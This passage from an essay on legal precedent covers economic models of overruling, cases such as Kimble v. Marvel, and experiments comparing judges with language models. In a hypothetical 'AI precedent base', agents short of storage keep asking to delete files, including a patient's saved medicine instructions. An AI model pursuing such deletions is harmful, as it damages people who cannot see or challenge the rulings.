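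That condition is important. *The Evolution of Precedent* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2005), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a rule that makes every dog owner pay when their dog bites someone. The best rule would make one exception, for the owner of a golden retriever that bit someone who had kicked it. If changing the law takes effort, a moderate judge may not bother with such a small improvement. A judge who dislikes people and loves dogs will change the rule to excuse the owner of any dog that was kicked, including a pit bull. If the moderate judge doesn't act, only the harmful change happens.

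The theorem also shows only that the law improves on average, not that it reaches the best rule. Gennaioli and Shleifer find that it does so only if every judge is unbiased, change is easy, and the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful. They call these conditions implausibly strict.

The last condition is surprising. With the costs in the table, the best rule based only on aggressiveness has a cut-off of one third, so an unbiased first judge would choose that. But the best rule based on both facts has a cut-off of one half. The second judge has to keep the cut-off of one third, so the cost of mistakes is about 11% higher than necessary. Both judges did their best with the facts in front of them, but the order in which the facts arrived still had a permanent effect. This is the path dependence that worried Hathaway, though the damage in this example is small.

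### Why overruling may do worse

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the instability of law*, conclude that overruling does not correct mistakes faster, even though it lets a court throw out the bad rule. In this companion model, judges look only at the dog's aggressiveness, and a later judge replaces the old cut-off with her own if she dislikes the old one enough to make the effort worthwhile.

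But if a strict judge dislikes a lenient rule enough to overrule it, a lenient judge will dislike the strict rule enough to do the same. With the judges from the table, the cost of mistakes jumps back and forth between $18 and $33 and averages $25.50, which is no better than keeping whichever rule came first. Nobody can predict what the next court will do, either.

The mechanism that Rubin and Priest described does not help much here. If people know which way a court leans, dog owners will challenge even a good rule when the judges are lenient, and victims will challenge it when the judges are strict. People then challenge good and bad rules equally often.

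Gennaioli and Shleifer find one exception. If unbiased judges are more willing to overrule than biased ones, and judges' views are not too far apart, the unbiased judges replace extreme rules with moderate ones that the biased judges don't dislike enough to reverse. The law then settles on the best rule even if only a few judges are unbiased. But Gennaioli and Shleifer think it is at least as plausible that, in some areas of law, the most biased judges are the most active in overruling.

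The contrast between the two models is a little unfair to overruling, because only a judge who distinguishes can bring in a new fact. Real courts often overrule because they have learned something. Fernandez and Ponzetto (2010), in *Stare Decisis*, show that if judges can see both facts and replace the whole rule, any judge who changes the law adopts the best rule immediately, because even biased judges prefer a rule that makes no mistakes. The argument against overruling is therefore strongest when the overruling reflects only a change of judges.

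Fernandez and Ponzetto's own model changes a different assumption. Gennaioli and Shleifer mostly assume that every permitted change takes a judge the same effort. Fernandez and Ponzetto assume that bigger changes take more effort, because the judge has to write an opinion presenting her decision as consistent with precedent, and that is harder when she departs further from it. She therefore moves the rule only part of the way towards her own view.

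Suppose each judge moves the cut-off a fifth of the way toward the one he prefers. A strict judge who prefers 0.2 and inherits a cut-off of 0.8 lowers it only to 0.68, and if a lenient judge comes next, he raises it only to about 0.70. Over many rulings, the cut-off stays mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and the cost of mistakes averages $19.50 instead of $25.50. The first ruling loses half its influence after about three more rulings.

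This is probably the closest any of the models comes to Cardozo's picture, because judges' quirks balance out even though nobody learns anything new. But the cut-off hovers around the average judge's view, which is 0.5 in this example, whereas the best single cut-off is one third. Gradual change evens out disagreements among judges but doesn't correct a bias that most of them share, and an early ruling made when understanding was poor may well reflect such a bias.

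Fernandez and Ponzetto also doubt that judges distinguish only on facts that matter. They describe how American courts made manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness by creating exceptions for particular products, including soap, hair dye, dog food and fish food. If judges could add irrelevant facts like these but could never revisit the old cut-off, biased judges would eventually make either all owners pay or none, and later judges could not undo this. They take the absence of such extreme rules as evidence that precedent binds less rigidly than Gennaioli and Shleifer assume.

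### From mail coaches to cars

The law on defective products is a standard example of gradual change. In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), a mail coach broke down because of a defect and injured its driver. An English court held that the man who had agreed to maintain the coach owed the driver nothing, because his contract was with the Postmaster General and not with the driver. American courts adopted the rule, and it came to protect manufacturers from claims by anyone who had not bought directly from them.

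Ten years later New York's highest court made an exception. In *Thomas v Winchester* (1852), a medicine dealer had mislabelled a jar of poison, and a woman fell ill after taking some that her husband had bought from a druggist. The court held the dealer liable because mislabelled poison endangers lives. Over the following decades New York courts extended the exception to cases such as a badly built scaffold and a coffee urn that exploded.

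In *MacPherson v Buick* (1916), a car's wooden wheel collapsed and the owner, who had bought the car from a dealer, was thrown out. Cardozo's opinion held Buick liable, reasoning that the exception to the old rule had never been just for poisons and explosives, and that it covered anything likely to endanger life if carelessly made. That left very little of the old rule. A federal appeals court had earlier ruled for Cadillac in a similar case, but it reversed itself when that case came back.

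Fernandez and Ponzetto point out that lawyers now date this kind of liability from *MacPherson*, although Cardozo presented his decision as an application of *Thomas v Winchester*. Their model would predict this, because a judge who wants a large change can justify it much more easily if his predecessors have already made most of it. The law then kept changing. In 1944 only a minority supported holding manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness, but by 1965 their view had prevailed.

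The episode is good but not overwhelming evidence that case law corrects itself. The change from *Winterbottom* to *MacPherson* took 74 years, and England kept its version of the rule until the ginger beer case in 1932. People injured in the meantime mostly got nothing from the manufacturers. It is also hard to say how far the original rule was a mistake. Far more people in 1916 than in 1842 used complicated machines made by companies they had never dealt with, and Cardozo wrote in *MacPherson* that precedents from the days of the stagecoach did not suit modern travel. Some of the apparent correction was probably the law adapting to new conditions.

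### Who is able to bring a challenge

Rubin's mechanism works only if the people a rule harms can go to court and have enough at stake to do so. Rubin (1982) sets out three possibilities in *Common Law and Statute Law*. If both sides expect the same kind of dispute again, as the farmers and the railways do, the law will probably move towards efficiency. If neither side does, they settle and the law stays as it is. If only one side does, the law comes to favor that side, whether or not this is efficient, because it can spend more on each case, keep bringing new ones, and wait for one with helpful facts.

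In one of his examples, a company with a monopoly has much more to gain from keeping it than any single customer has from ending it, so he would expect judge-made law to favor monopolies.

Suppose the people a bad rule harms are scattered and challenge it in only 5% of years, while the people who would profit from it challenge the good rule in 10%. If courts change half of the rules that people challenge, then by the earlier calculation the good rule is in force only a third of the time, and the process that was supposed to remove bad rules ends up favoring them.

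Some people cannot bring a challenge at all. Under the old common law, a married woman lost much of her separate legal identity and generally could not sue without her husband. Married women therefore had the strongest reason to challenge these rules but were the least able to. Rubin notes that they gained the power to buy and sell land mainly through statutes rather than court rulings.

An AI precedent base could easily have this problem. Agents that run short of storage would ask every day to delete files, and each request could produce another ruling. A patient whose instructions are deleted may never find out why her medicines stopped, and even if she does, she may be unable to ask an adjudicator to review the deletion. Unless somebody brings challenges for people like her, the rulings might drift towards allowing more deletion.

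The history of product liability does not fit Rubin's account very neatly. Manufacturers face claims repeatedly, whereas an injured driver usually sues once, so by his reasoning the law should have moved in the manufacturers' favor, but it moved against them. Rubin later argued, with Martin Bailey, that the lawyers who represent injured people shaped modern accident law. These lawyers bring similar cases throughout their careers, so they have the lasting interest that their clients lack. This could reconcile Rubin's account with the history, but it also means that the law moves towards whatever suits the lawyers, which may not be best for everyone else.

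Landes and Posner (1978), in *Adjudication as a Private Good*, objected that a lawsuit may strengthen a precedent instead of overturning it. If people challenge a bad rule three times as often as a good one, courts also get three times as many opportunities to reaffirm the bad one. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, argued that the rules already in force affect which disputes reach the courts, so judges see a skewed sample of cases and may not be able to tell which rule is better even if they want to.

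By 1998 Rubin accepted that models like his had failed to explain why the common law would be efficient, perhaps because it is less efficient than Posner believed. *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law* (Zywicki 2002) argues that the common law tended towards efficiency in the nineteenth century but later lost that tendency, partly because organized litigants pushed for rules that benefited themselves. Economists who traced one American rule, about financial losses in construction disputes, over several decades did not find it becoming stable.

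## Why a wrong ruling may be worth keeping

Most lawyers think a court should not overrule every earlier ruling it now thinks wrong, even if mistakes in case law are corrected slowly or not at all. They think a settled rule has some value even when it is wrong. Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic statement of this view in his dissent in the US Supreme Court case *Burnet v. Coronado Oil & Gas Co.* (1932). He wrote that following precedent is usually wise, because in most matters it is more important that the law be "settled than that it be settled right".

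Brandeis was arguing for overruling a precedent. An oil company had leased land from Oklahoma, which used its share of the oil to pay for schools. The majority followed a ruling from ten years earlier and held that the federal government could not tax the company's profits. Brandeis thought that ruling was wrong and was costing the public a lot of money. He accepted that courts should usually keep even a seriously mistaken ruling if a legislature can correct it, but ordinary legislation cannot correct a ruling on the federal Constitution. By 1932 only two constitutional amendments had undone the Court's decisions, and one of them had taken eighteen years of campaigning.

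Brandeis also gave less weight to rulings that really depend on a finding of fact, because the first court may have had poor evidence and conditions may have changed since. The ruling that a saved memory is "only a file" is one of these, so by his reasoning later adjudicators should be fairly free to reopen it.

### What settlement is worth

The best-known argument for keeping a wrong ruling is that people have relied on it. They sign contracts, buy property and plan businesses around it, and they lose out if a court changes it. But the legal scholar Randy Kozel (2013) asks whether it is reasonable to rely on a ruling that everyone knows a court can overrule. If courts overruled freely, sensible people would rely on rulings less, leaving less reliance to protect. Kozel also points to society's broader interest in managing the disruption that legal change causes.

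Another argument is that courts should treat identical claims equally. If one tenant wins in March and another with the same claim loses in June only because the judges changed their minds, the second tenant has a grievance. This argument is less persuasive when the March ruling was wrong, since equal treatment then means repeating the mistake against a second landlord.

Waldron (2012), in *Stare Decisis and the Rule of Law*, gives a version of the argument that does not depend on comparing the two tenants. He accepts that courts should not lightly overturn precedents, but notes that this can't explain why rulings should become precedents at all. So he starts with the first judge, who must decide by a general rule and not just pick a winner. If later judges ignore that rule, the first judge's claim to have applied a general rule becomes a pretense. Waldron considers this a strong but not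 absolute case for precedent. Kozel replies that keeping a flawed precedent can also damage the rule of law, so the case for keeping it depends on the net effect.

Precedent also saves courts and litigants effort, but Hathaway lists that saving as one cause of lock-in, so it is hard to get the benefit without the risk.

Finally, deferring to precedent reduces each judge's effect on the direction of the law, according to *Stare Decisis and the Separation of Power*, an essay published by the Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. But the power the current judge gives up goes to whoever ruled first, who may have known less. In *Precedent and Jurisprudential Disagreement*, written before she joined the Supreme Court, Barrett argues that a weak presumption in favor of precedent is a good compromise because it keeps the law fairly stable while leaving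 room for justices who disagree about how to interpret the Constitution.

### A royalty on a Spider-Man toy

The Supreme Court used most of these arguments in *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015). Stephen Kimble had patented a toy that shoots foam string from the palm of the hand, like Spider-Man's webs. He sued Marvel for infringement, and in the settlement Marvel bought the patent for about half a million dollars plus 3% of future sales, with no end date.

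Neither side knew about *Brulotte v. Thys* (1964), in which the Supreme Court had held that nobody can enforce a promise to pay royalties for using an invention after its patent expires. Marvel later found the case and asked a court to confirm that it could stop paying when Kimble's patent expired in 2010. The lower courts agreed because *Brulotte* bound them, although the appeals court called the rule counterintuitive. Kimble then asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Brulotte*.

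Economists and legal scholars had criticized *Brulotte* for years. Royalties paid over a longer period are usually lower, which can make a new product cheaper while the patent lasts and help companies short of cash afford a license. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, saw no error in this analysis but kept the rule. She pointed out that precedent makes a difference only when the earlier decision was wrong, because a correct one would stand without it. The Court therefore requires a "special justification" for overruling a decision, beyond the belief that it was wrong.

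Her main reason was that *Brulotte* interpreted a statute, so Congress could change the rule. Congress had amended patent law repeatedly since 1964 and had declined to pass bills that would have replaced *Brulotte* with a more flexible test. She added that:

- companies may have written contracts with the rule in mind, though she admitted that the Court did not know whether they had;
- the parts of patent law behind the rule had not changed, and overruling it could threaten related precedents;
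- the rule is very easy to apply, while Kimble's alternative would require an expensive inquiry into each market;
- nobody had produced evidence that the rule reduced innovation, and companies could often get around it, for example by spreading the payments for a 20-year patent over 40 years.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two others, argued in dissent that *Brulotte* did not really interpret the statute, which says nothing about royalties after a patent expires. In his view, the Court had made policy based on a bad economic theory and should correct its own policy mistakes. He also doubted that Congress's silence meant approval, because a bill must pass both houses and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. He said Marvel had offered no evidence that anyone relied on the rule, but it had plainly upset what Kimble and Marvel both expected when they made their deal.

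Alito has the better argument about reliance. Kagan counted possible reliance in favor of keeping the rule, but did not count a possible loss of innovation against it. That is consistent only if the side that wants change must always prove its case. Her point about Congress is stronger, although it works best when Congress is likely to act.

*Relative Stare Decisis* (2025) finds broad agreement that precedents on statutes deserve more protection than constitutional precedents, even after the Court overturned landmark precedents on abortion and affirmative action. But a court can't determine from this comparison alone how much protection a particular statutory precedent deserves.

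### When overruling pays

A simple formula can show how much protection a ruling should get. Suppose a court must choose between an old rule and a proposed one, and exactly one of them is right. Let p be the probability that the old rule is wrong, S the total future loss from applying the wrong rule, and T the loss from switching rules, including broken plans, rewritten contracts and dependent rulings that courts have to reconsider.

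If the court keeps the old rule, its expected loss is p × S. If it overrules, it pays T for certain and also loses S if the new rule turns out to be the wrong one, so its expected loss is T + (1 − p) × S. Overruling is better when

p × S > T + (1 − p) × S, which simplifies to p > 1/2 + T/(2S).

If changing the old rule did no harm, the court should overrule it whenever it thought the rule more likely wrong than right. The table gives the threshold for overruling under some invented figures.

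| Cost of changing (T) | How sure the court must be if S is 500 | If S is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | More than 51% | More than 55% |
| 100 | More than 60% | Never worth overruling |
| 400 | More than 90% | Never worth overruling |

When T is at least as large as S, the court should keep the old rule even if it is certain that the rule is wrong. This can happen because changing the rule would be very disruptive, or because so few future cases will involve it that the mistake hardly matters anymore.

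T usually grows as people and later rulings come to depend on the old rule. Suppose T starts at 10 and rises by 20 a year, while S stays at 500. The threshold then starts at 51% and rises by two percentage points a year. Suppose also that the court starts out 55% sure that the rule is wrong and becomes one percentage point surer each year with experience. Overruling is worthwhile for a little under four years. After ten years the court is 65% sure but would need to be more than 71% sure. It should now keep the rule, even though it should have overruled it at the start and has since become surer that the rule is wrong.

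The formula leaves out what the court could learn by waiting. Suppose the court is 62% sure that the old rule is wrong, S is 500 and T is 100. The expected loss is 290 from overruling and 310 from keeping the rule, so the formula favors overruling. But suppose also that the court will know in a year which rule is right, and that a year under the wrong rule adds a loss of 50. If the court waits and overrules only if the old rule proves wrong, its expected loss is 0.62 × (50 + 100) = 93.

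The formula also leaves out the possibility of a second reversal. In this example, a court that overrules now and switches back if it was mistaken has an expected cost of 100 + 0.38 × (50 + 100) = 157, which is much better than 290 but still worse than waiting. Waiting would be worse only if the cost of changing the old rule roughly doubled during the year, which could easily happen if that rule were recent and people were just starting to use it. Repeated reversals also do harm beyond any single case because they make the law unstable, as the model of strict and lenient judges showed.

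In *Kimble*, the justices disagreed mostly about how much harm keeping the old ruling would do and how much disruption overruling it would cause. Kagan thought the harm might be small and the disruption real, while Alito thought nearly the opposite. If a legislature is likely to fix a mistake soon, leaving it in place does less harm, so the threshold for a court to overrule it is higher. But Congress had not fixed this one in fifty years, so the chance that it would do so probably did not reduce the expected harm by much.

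### Rulings that are plainly wrong

Some judges and scholars reject this kind of weighing. Caleb Nelson, a law professor, defended a different approach in a 2001 article on demonstrably erroneous precedents. As *Special Justifications* summarizes it, a court should keep a precedent that was a close call but may overrule one that is obviously wrong, even if it has no further problem such as an outdated factual assumption.

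Justice Clarence Thomas drew on Nelson's work in *Gamble v. United States* (2019). Terance Gamble had pleaded guilty in an Alabama court to possessing a gun as a convicted felon, and federal prosecutors then charged him for the same conduct. He asked the Court to overrule its long-standing rule that a state and the federal government may each punish the same act. The Court refused. Thomas agreed with the result because he was not persuaded the precedents were wrong, but he wrote separately about stare decisis.

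Thomas thought that a law's meaning is usually clear, but accepted that its wording sometimes allows more than one reasonable reading. If an earlier court chose one of those readings, later courts may keep it but don't have to. If it chose a reading the text does not permit, he considered the decision demonstrably erroneous and thought the Court should not follow it, however much people have relied on it. He argued that judges swear to support the Constitution rather than their predecessors' opinions, and that keeping an impermissible reading amounts to making law. He would apply the same rule to statutes, however easily Congress could amend them. He also complained that the Court's usual list of factors for overruling lets five justices defend whatever result they want. Hoyer (2026) likewise finds that the Court's criteria for overruling resemble the balancing tests that judges who prefer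 clear rules usually distrust.

However, Thomas's rule does not remove that discretion. *Precedent and Discretion* argues that the rule leaves each justice largely free to follow a precedent or not, which turns precedent from a limit on judges' discretion into a source of it. The rule's results also depend on the judge's view of the law. Nelson himself noted, in a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that judges who think the law gives definite answers are more likely to find past decisions demonstrably wrong.

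Nelson's approach and the formula often lead to the same decision. Suppose a court is 55% sure of the error in a close call and 95% sure in an obvious mistake. If S is 500 and T is between 50 and 450, both approaches favor keeping the first ruling and overruling the second. They disagree when change does little harm (T below 50), because the formula then favors overruling close calls too, and when it does great harm (T above 450), because the formula then favors keeping even obvious mistakes.

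*When Should the Supreme Court Follow its Own Mistaken Precedents?*, also on The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a strong argument that the Court misread the Constitution in the 1870s when it let Congress issue paper money. Reversing that decision now would be enormously disruptive, so the post suggests that people may have to live with the mistake. Thomas's rule would require the Court to correct it if the error is demonstrable, which is hard to accept. But the post points out that most commentators have no general theory of how much reliance is enough to justify keeping a wrong ruling. The formula doesn't supply one either, since nobody can measure S and T very accurately.

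Thomas's argument also depends on a written law that ranks above the rulings. He concedes that the Court's approach might have made sense in a common law system, where judges developed the law themselves. His view could apply to an AI precedent base if adjudicators were applying written principles, because a ruling might then clearly contradict the text. Without such a text, it would be harder to say what made a ruling demonstrably wrong.

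### Rulings that few people have relied on

Reliance is a weak argument for keeping a new ruling, because people have had little time to act on it. A week after the first ruling on saved memories, changing it might only require writing a new one and telling a few agents, so the threshold would be barely above one half. The other arguments for settlement are also weaker, since the old rule has governed few people and adjudicators have put little effort into it. In his *Kimble* dissent, Alito quoted an earlier decision in which the Court said that reconsidering a precedent is particularly appropriate when judges made the rule, experience has exposed its faults and a change would not upset expectations. A week may not provide enough experience to judge the rule, so waiting can make sense if the deletions are rare or reversible.

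Reliance does not always favor keeping an old ruling. Kimble relied on a promise that *Brulotte* made unenforceable, and patients who store instructions in an agent's memory rely on them staying there. If more patients depend on saved memories than agents depend on deleting them, reliance is a reason to overrule. When the two groups have relied on different rules, a court can sometimes protect those who followed the old one by applying the new rule only to later events.

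## How strongly precedent binds human judges and language models

The case for keeping a wrong ruling assumes that judges follow rulings they disagree with, which many scholars doubt. The American legal realists of the early twentieth century thought judges often decide cases based on policy or personal feeling and then cite whichever precedents support the result. If the realists were right, lock-in is weaker than Hathaway believes, because a judge who dislikes an early ruling can usually get around it.

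### Justices who kept dissenting

The political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth looked for the influence of precedent in the votes of US Supreme Court justices. A justice who helped make a precedent will probably vote for it again whether or not she feels bound by it, so the useful evidence comes from the justices who dissented. If precedent binds them, they should accept the new rule in later cases even though they voted against it.

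According to SCOTUSblog, a news site about the U.S. Supreme Court, Segal and Spaeth wrote in a 1996 article that justices who dissent in important cases keep dissenting as precedent builds up against them. For example, a justice who dissented from *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling, might also dissent from later rulings that revisited the question. In *Majority Rule or Minority Will*, Spaeth and Segal concluded that precedent hardly ever influences the justices, except slightly in the least prominent cases.

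Studies of the US Supreme Court are weaker evidence of how precedent binds judges on other courts, because no higher court can reverse the justices and they mostly choose cases in which the law is unclear. Even for the Supreme Court, *The US Supreme Court's Incorporation and Interpretation of Precedent* found that precedent had some influence. The Court's earlier treatment of a precedent affected whether justices later interpreted it in a strongly negative way, which should not happen if they simply vote for the results they prefer.

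The title of legal scholar Gerhardt's *The Limited Path Dependency of Precedent* (2005) suggests a milder view, that earlier rulings shape later ones only up to a point. According to Vermeule's *New Republic* review of Gerhardt's later book, *The Power of Precedent*, Gerhardt thinks justices follow a "golden rule" of respecting other justices' precedents as they want others to respect the ones they favor. Gerhardt also shows that the Court very rarely overrules a precedent and that individual justices rarely ask it to.

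Both findings could be true. A justice who dislikes a precedent may keep voting for the results she prefers without asking the Court to overrule it. A mistaken early ruling could then remain law for decades but affect fewer decisions than we would expect from its age.

An experiment can test how strongly precedent binds judges by giving different judges different precedents and keeping the rest of the case the same. Votes in real cases can't settle the question, because nobody knows how the same justices would have voted under a different precedent.

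### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave about 30 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied personnel and weapons to an army he knew was committing war crimes, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting them. The only question on appeal was whether substantial help is enough for guilt, or whether the helper must specifically direct it at the crimes.

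Each judge received written arguments from both sides and one earlier ruling by the tribunal's appeals judges. Some got a ruling that specific direction is unnecessary, which supported the conviction. The others got a ruling that included specific direction in the definition of aiding and abetting, which supported an acquittal. For some judges the defendant was a Croat who regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, and for others he was a Serb who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. His attitude after the war should have had no bearing on the legal question.

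The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the conviction, but the share who upheld it differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) later compared these judges with a language model. (This is Eric Posner, not the Richard Posner who thought the common law tends towards efficiency.) The paper's figures imply that the judges upheld the conviction about 65% of the time when the precedent supported it and 86% when the precedent opposed it. With so few judges, this backwards result is probably due to chance.

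In *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (2020), published as *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues extended the experiment to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Outside the United States, they added a much stronger precedent, the tribunal's actual decision to acquit the general, with the names and some facts changed. It dealt with the same conduct as the judges' case, so any judge who followed it had to acquit.

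Even with this precedent, the share of judges who upheld the conviction was only six percentage points lower than with the opposing ruling, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The defendant's character made a nine-point difference. Judges from India and the United States, the two common law countries in the study, followed the precedents no more than the other judges did.

However, the results don't rule out a sizable effect. They are statistically compatible with odds of upholding the conviction up to four times as high under one precedent as under the other. For example, if judges upheld the conviction 85% of the time under the precedent that supported it, a quarter of those odds would mean upholding it 59% of the time under the strongest precedent against it.

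The Chinese judges did seem to follow the strong precedent. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019), 60% of the judges who received it reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those who received the other two precedents. This is surprising because China's highest court forbids judges from citing ordinary past rulings as the basis for a judgment. But only about ten of the 48 Chinese judges received the strong precedent, so the 60% is about six judges.

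The precedent apparently affected the Chinese judges' decisions, but only 29% of them mentioned it in their reasons. It had no detectable effect on the American judges' decisions, but 61% of them mentioned it. Citations are therefore a poor guide to how much an early ruling influenced a later one.

The kind of precedent involved also partly explains the weak results. Posner and Saran describe the precedents as persuasive rather than binding, and the American judges could easily justify not following the two they saw. One mentioned specific direction only in passing, and the other concerned an officer who belonged to the same organization as the people who committed the crimes.

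Spamann and colleagues accept that precedent clearly matters in other settings. When the US Supreme Court ruled in favor of same-sex marriage in 2015, every American court followed it, including courts that had decided the other way. The Court's opinion cited over 100 precedents, none of them directly on point, and Spamann and colleagues suspect that such precedents have little effect on decisions. If so, lock-in should be stronger where a higher court has ruled on exactly the same question than where judges have to extend a ruling to something new.

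### A car accident in another state

*Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) used a more ordinary case, in which the law was supposed to bind. A woman was severely injured in a car accident while her friend was driving. Her pain and similar losses came to $750,000, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The accident happened in one of these states, and she and her friend lived in the other. Sixty-one US federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

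Some of the judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The rest had to imagine sitting in South Dakota, whose supreme court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied which person deserved more sympathy.

The judges reached the expected result in 52% of cases (10 of 13 in Wyoming and 22 of 48 in South Dakota), about the same as chance. Klerman and Spamann found "at best weak evidence that the law matters" and no sign that sympathy mattered.

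Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) gives the case-by-case figures. The judges applied the cap in 9 of the 28 cases (32%) where the law seemed to call for it, and in 10 of the 33 (30%) where it did not, so on these figures the law made almost no difference. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann noted that many judges gave full compensation even when the law seemed to require the cap. Posner and Saran suggest that judges thought it unfair to deny a badly injured woman most of her damages, though they accept that the sample is too small to prove this.

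They also doubt that all the South Dakota judges who departed from the expected result were wrong. South Dakota's test lists several contacts to consider, including where the injury happened, and the materials contained arguments for either state. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there. If that was a legitimate use of discretion, only the decisions of the 13 Wyoming judges clearly show whether judges follow the law. Ten of them followed it, but with a sample that small the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 95%.

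### The same cases given to language models

For *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They ran each combination of precedent and defendant 25 times, for 100 runs in total. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for the model to read with everything else, so it worked from summaries it had written in earlier steps. The table compares GPT-4o's decisions with those of the American judges and of 91 law students in a repeat of the original experiment. The percentages are derived from differences that Posner and Saran report.

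| Who decided | Conviction upheld when the precedent supported it | When the precedent opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% |

Like the students, GPT-4o responded to the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. But when the precedent pointed towards acquittal, it still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of the runs. Posner and Saran suggest that it tends to uphold convictions because appeals courts usually agree with the court below.

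They then tried six other models. Five responded to the precedent in the expected direction. The exception was GPT-4.1, which went against the precedent at one setting and with it at another. (The setting controls how random the model's answers are.)

The car accident case produced a much clearer result. GPT-5 reached the expected outcome in all 200 of Posner and Saran's runs. The table shows how other models did.

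| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The most advanced models in the test followed the law most strictly. Some of the weaker models avoided the cap much as the judges did. GPT-4o got 21 South Dakota decisions wrong, and in 7 of them it mentioned that Nebraska has no cap. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

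Running GPT-5 200 times is closer to asking one judge the same questions over and over than to asking 200 judges, so the results show how consistent the model is but reveal little about how another model would decide. A consistent model can also make the same mistake every time. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the state where both people lived, which was correct in every South Dakota run but in none of the Wyoming runs.

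GPT-5's perfect score may also be a weakness. If South Dakota law does leave room for judgment, a model that reaches the same result every time may be treating an open question as settled.

Posner and Saran are not sure that the models are better judges than people. Their main reason is that GPT-4o decided like the students, and few people think that students make better judges than professionals. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because a timed exercise with one clear legal question and all the materials supplied is much like a law exam. Students could do well at it and still be worse at running a court. The comparison does show that following the law closely in such an exercise doesn't require judicial experience.

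### Refusing to apply a bad ruling

When a judge refuses to apply a bad precedent, she spares at least one person its effects. If the case then goes to a higher court, or other judges follow her, the rule itself may change. A model that always applies the law it is given would remove this way of escaping bad precedents. The experiments only partly support that worry, because many of the judges who departed from the law don't seem to have been resisting it.

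In the accident case, 19 judges avoided a cap on compensation that the law seemed to require. Only two, both in Wyoming, openly relied on an exception for public policy. Nine of the other 17 said or implied that the two people lived in different states, because they wrongly considered where the driver lived when the case came to court rather than at the time of the accident. None of the 17 mentioned the cap. Some may have wanted to give full compensation and settled on a reason that allowed it, but others probably made a mistake in a hurry. A model that avoids such mistakes is an improvement wherever the rule is a good one.

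A judge who avoids a rule without saying so also does little to correct it. The injured woman gets her money, but later courts have no new reason to reconsider the rule.

The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, soon after the judges took part in the experiment in 2017 and 2018. GPT-5 still applied it in 2025 whenever the law in the experiment's materials called for it, because the cap was in force in those materials and the experiment tested whether the model would follow them. Many of the judges had avoided applying the cap before the higher court rejected it, though they did not exactly foresee its decision, which relied on the right to a jury trial.

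Refusals are also useful as a warning if judges refuse to apply bad rulings more often than good ones. Suppose judges refuse to apply a bad ruling in 20% of cases and a good one in 10%. Five refusals in 20 cases are then about 5.5 times as likely if the ruling is bad, which gives a higher court a reason to review the ruling. If judges refuse to apply good and bad rulings equally often, the court learns nothing from their refusals. It also learns nothing from a model that never refuses, however many cases the model decides.

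Having many different judges helps too. Cardozo thought that judges' quirks balance out over time, but that requires judges with different quirks. If one model applies every ruling in an AI precedent base, there is no later judge to see the matter differently.

Restoring this variety by instruction may be hard. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide the war crimes appeal as a legal realist would, in the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent against him. The model upheld the conviction and defended the precedent with policy arguments. It could predict that judges with other philosophies would acquit him, but it did not acquit him when told to adopt those philosophies. A newer model might respond differently.

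None of these experiments used a precedent that was plainly mistaken. The closest was the disguised acquittal in the seven-country study. Less than a year after the real decision, another panel of the tribunal's appeals judges rejected its reasoning at length, but the judges in the experiment did not know that. Most of them upheld the conviction despite the acquittal. Since they upheld it at nearly the same rate whichever precedent they read, this does not show that they recognized the acquittal as a mistake. Posner and Saran did not give this precedent to the models.

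In the storage example, a human adjudicator who opened a saved memory and found a patient's request for medicine might refuse to treat it as "only a file", even after a dozen rulings that it was. The results for GPT-5 suggest that a model might follow the rulings and allow the deletion. The model might also notice the problem and mention it if asked, but Posner and Saran did not test this, because they asked GPT-5 only for a decision and a short explanation.

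## How often and how quickly courts reverse themselves

A bad ruling that a judge avoids in one case still stands until a court overrules it or a legislature replaces it. The fullest record of how often courts overrule themselves comes from the US Supreme Court, which rarely does so. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*, published in April 2026, reports that 236 of the 29,202 cases the Court had decided by the end of its 2024 term overruled an earlier decision. The first, in 1810, overruled a decision made two years earlier. In the UK, Burrows counted 17 explicit uses of the Practice Statement up to March 2024, or about one every three and a half years.

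### What the counts can and can't show

Pew divides the Court's history into periods of 20 terms (a term is the Court's working year), and the table shows three of them. The last column is the number of overruling cases in each period divided by the number of cases the Court had decided before that period began, using Pew's totals.

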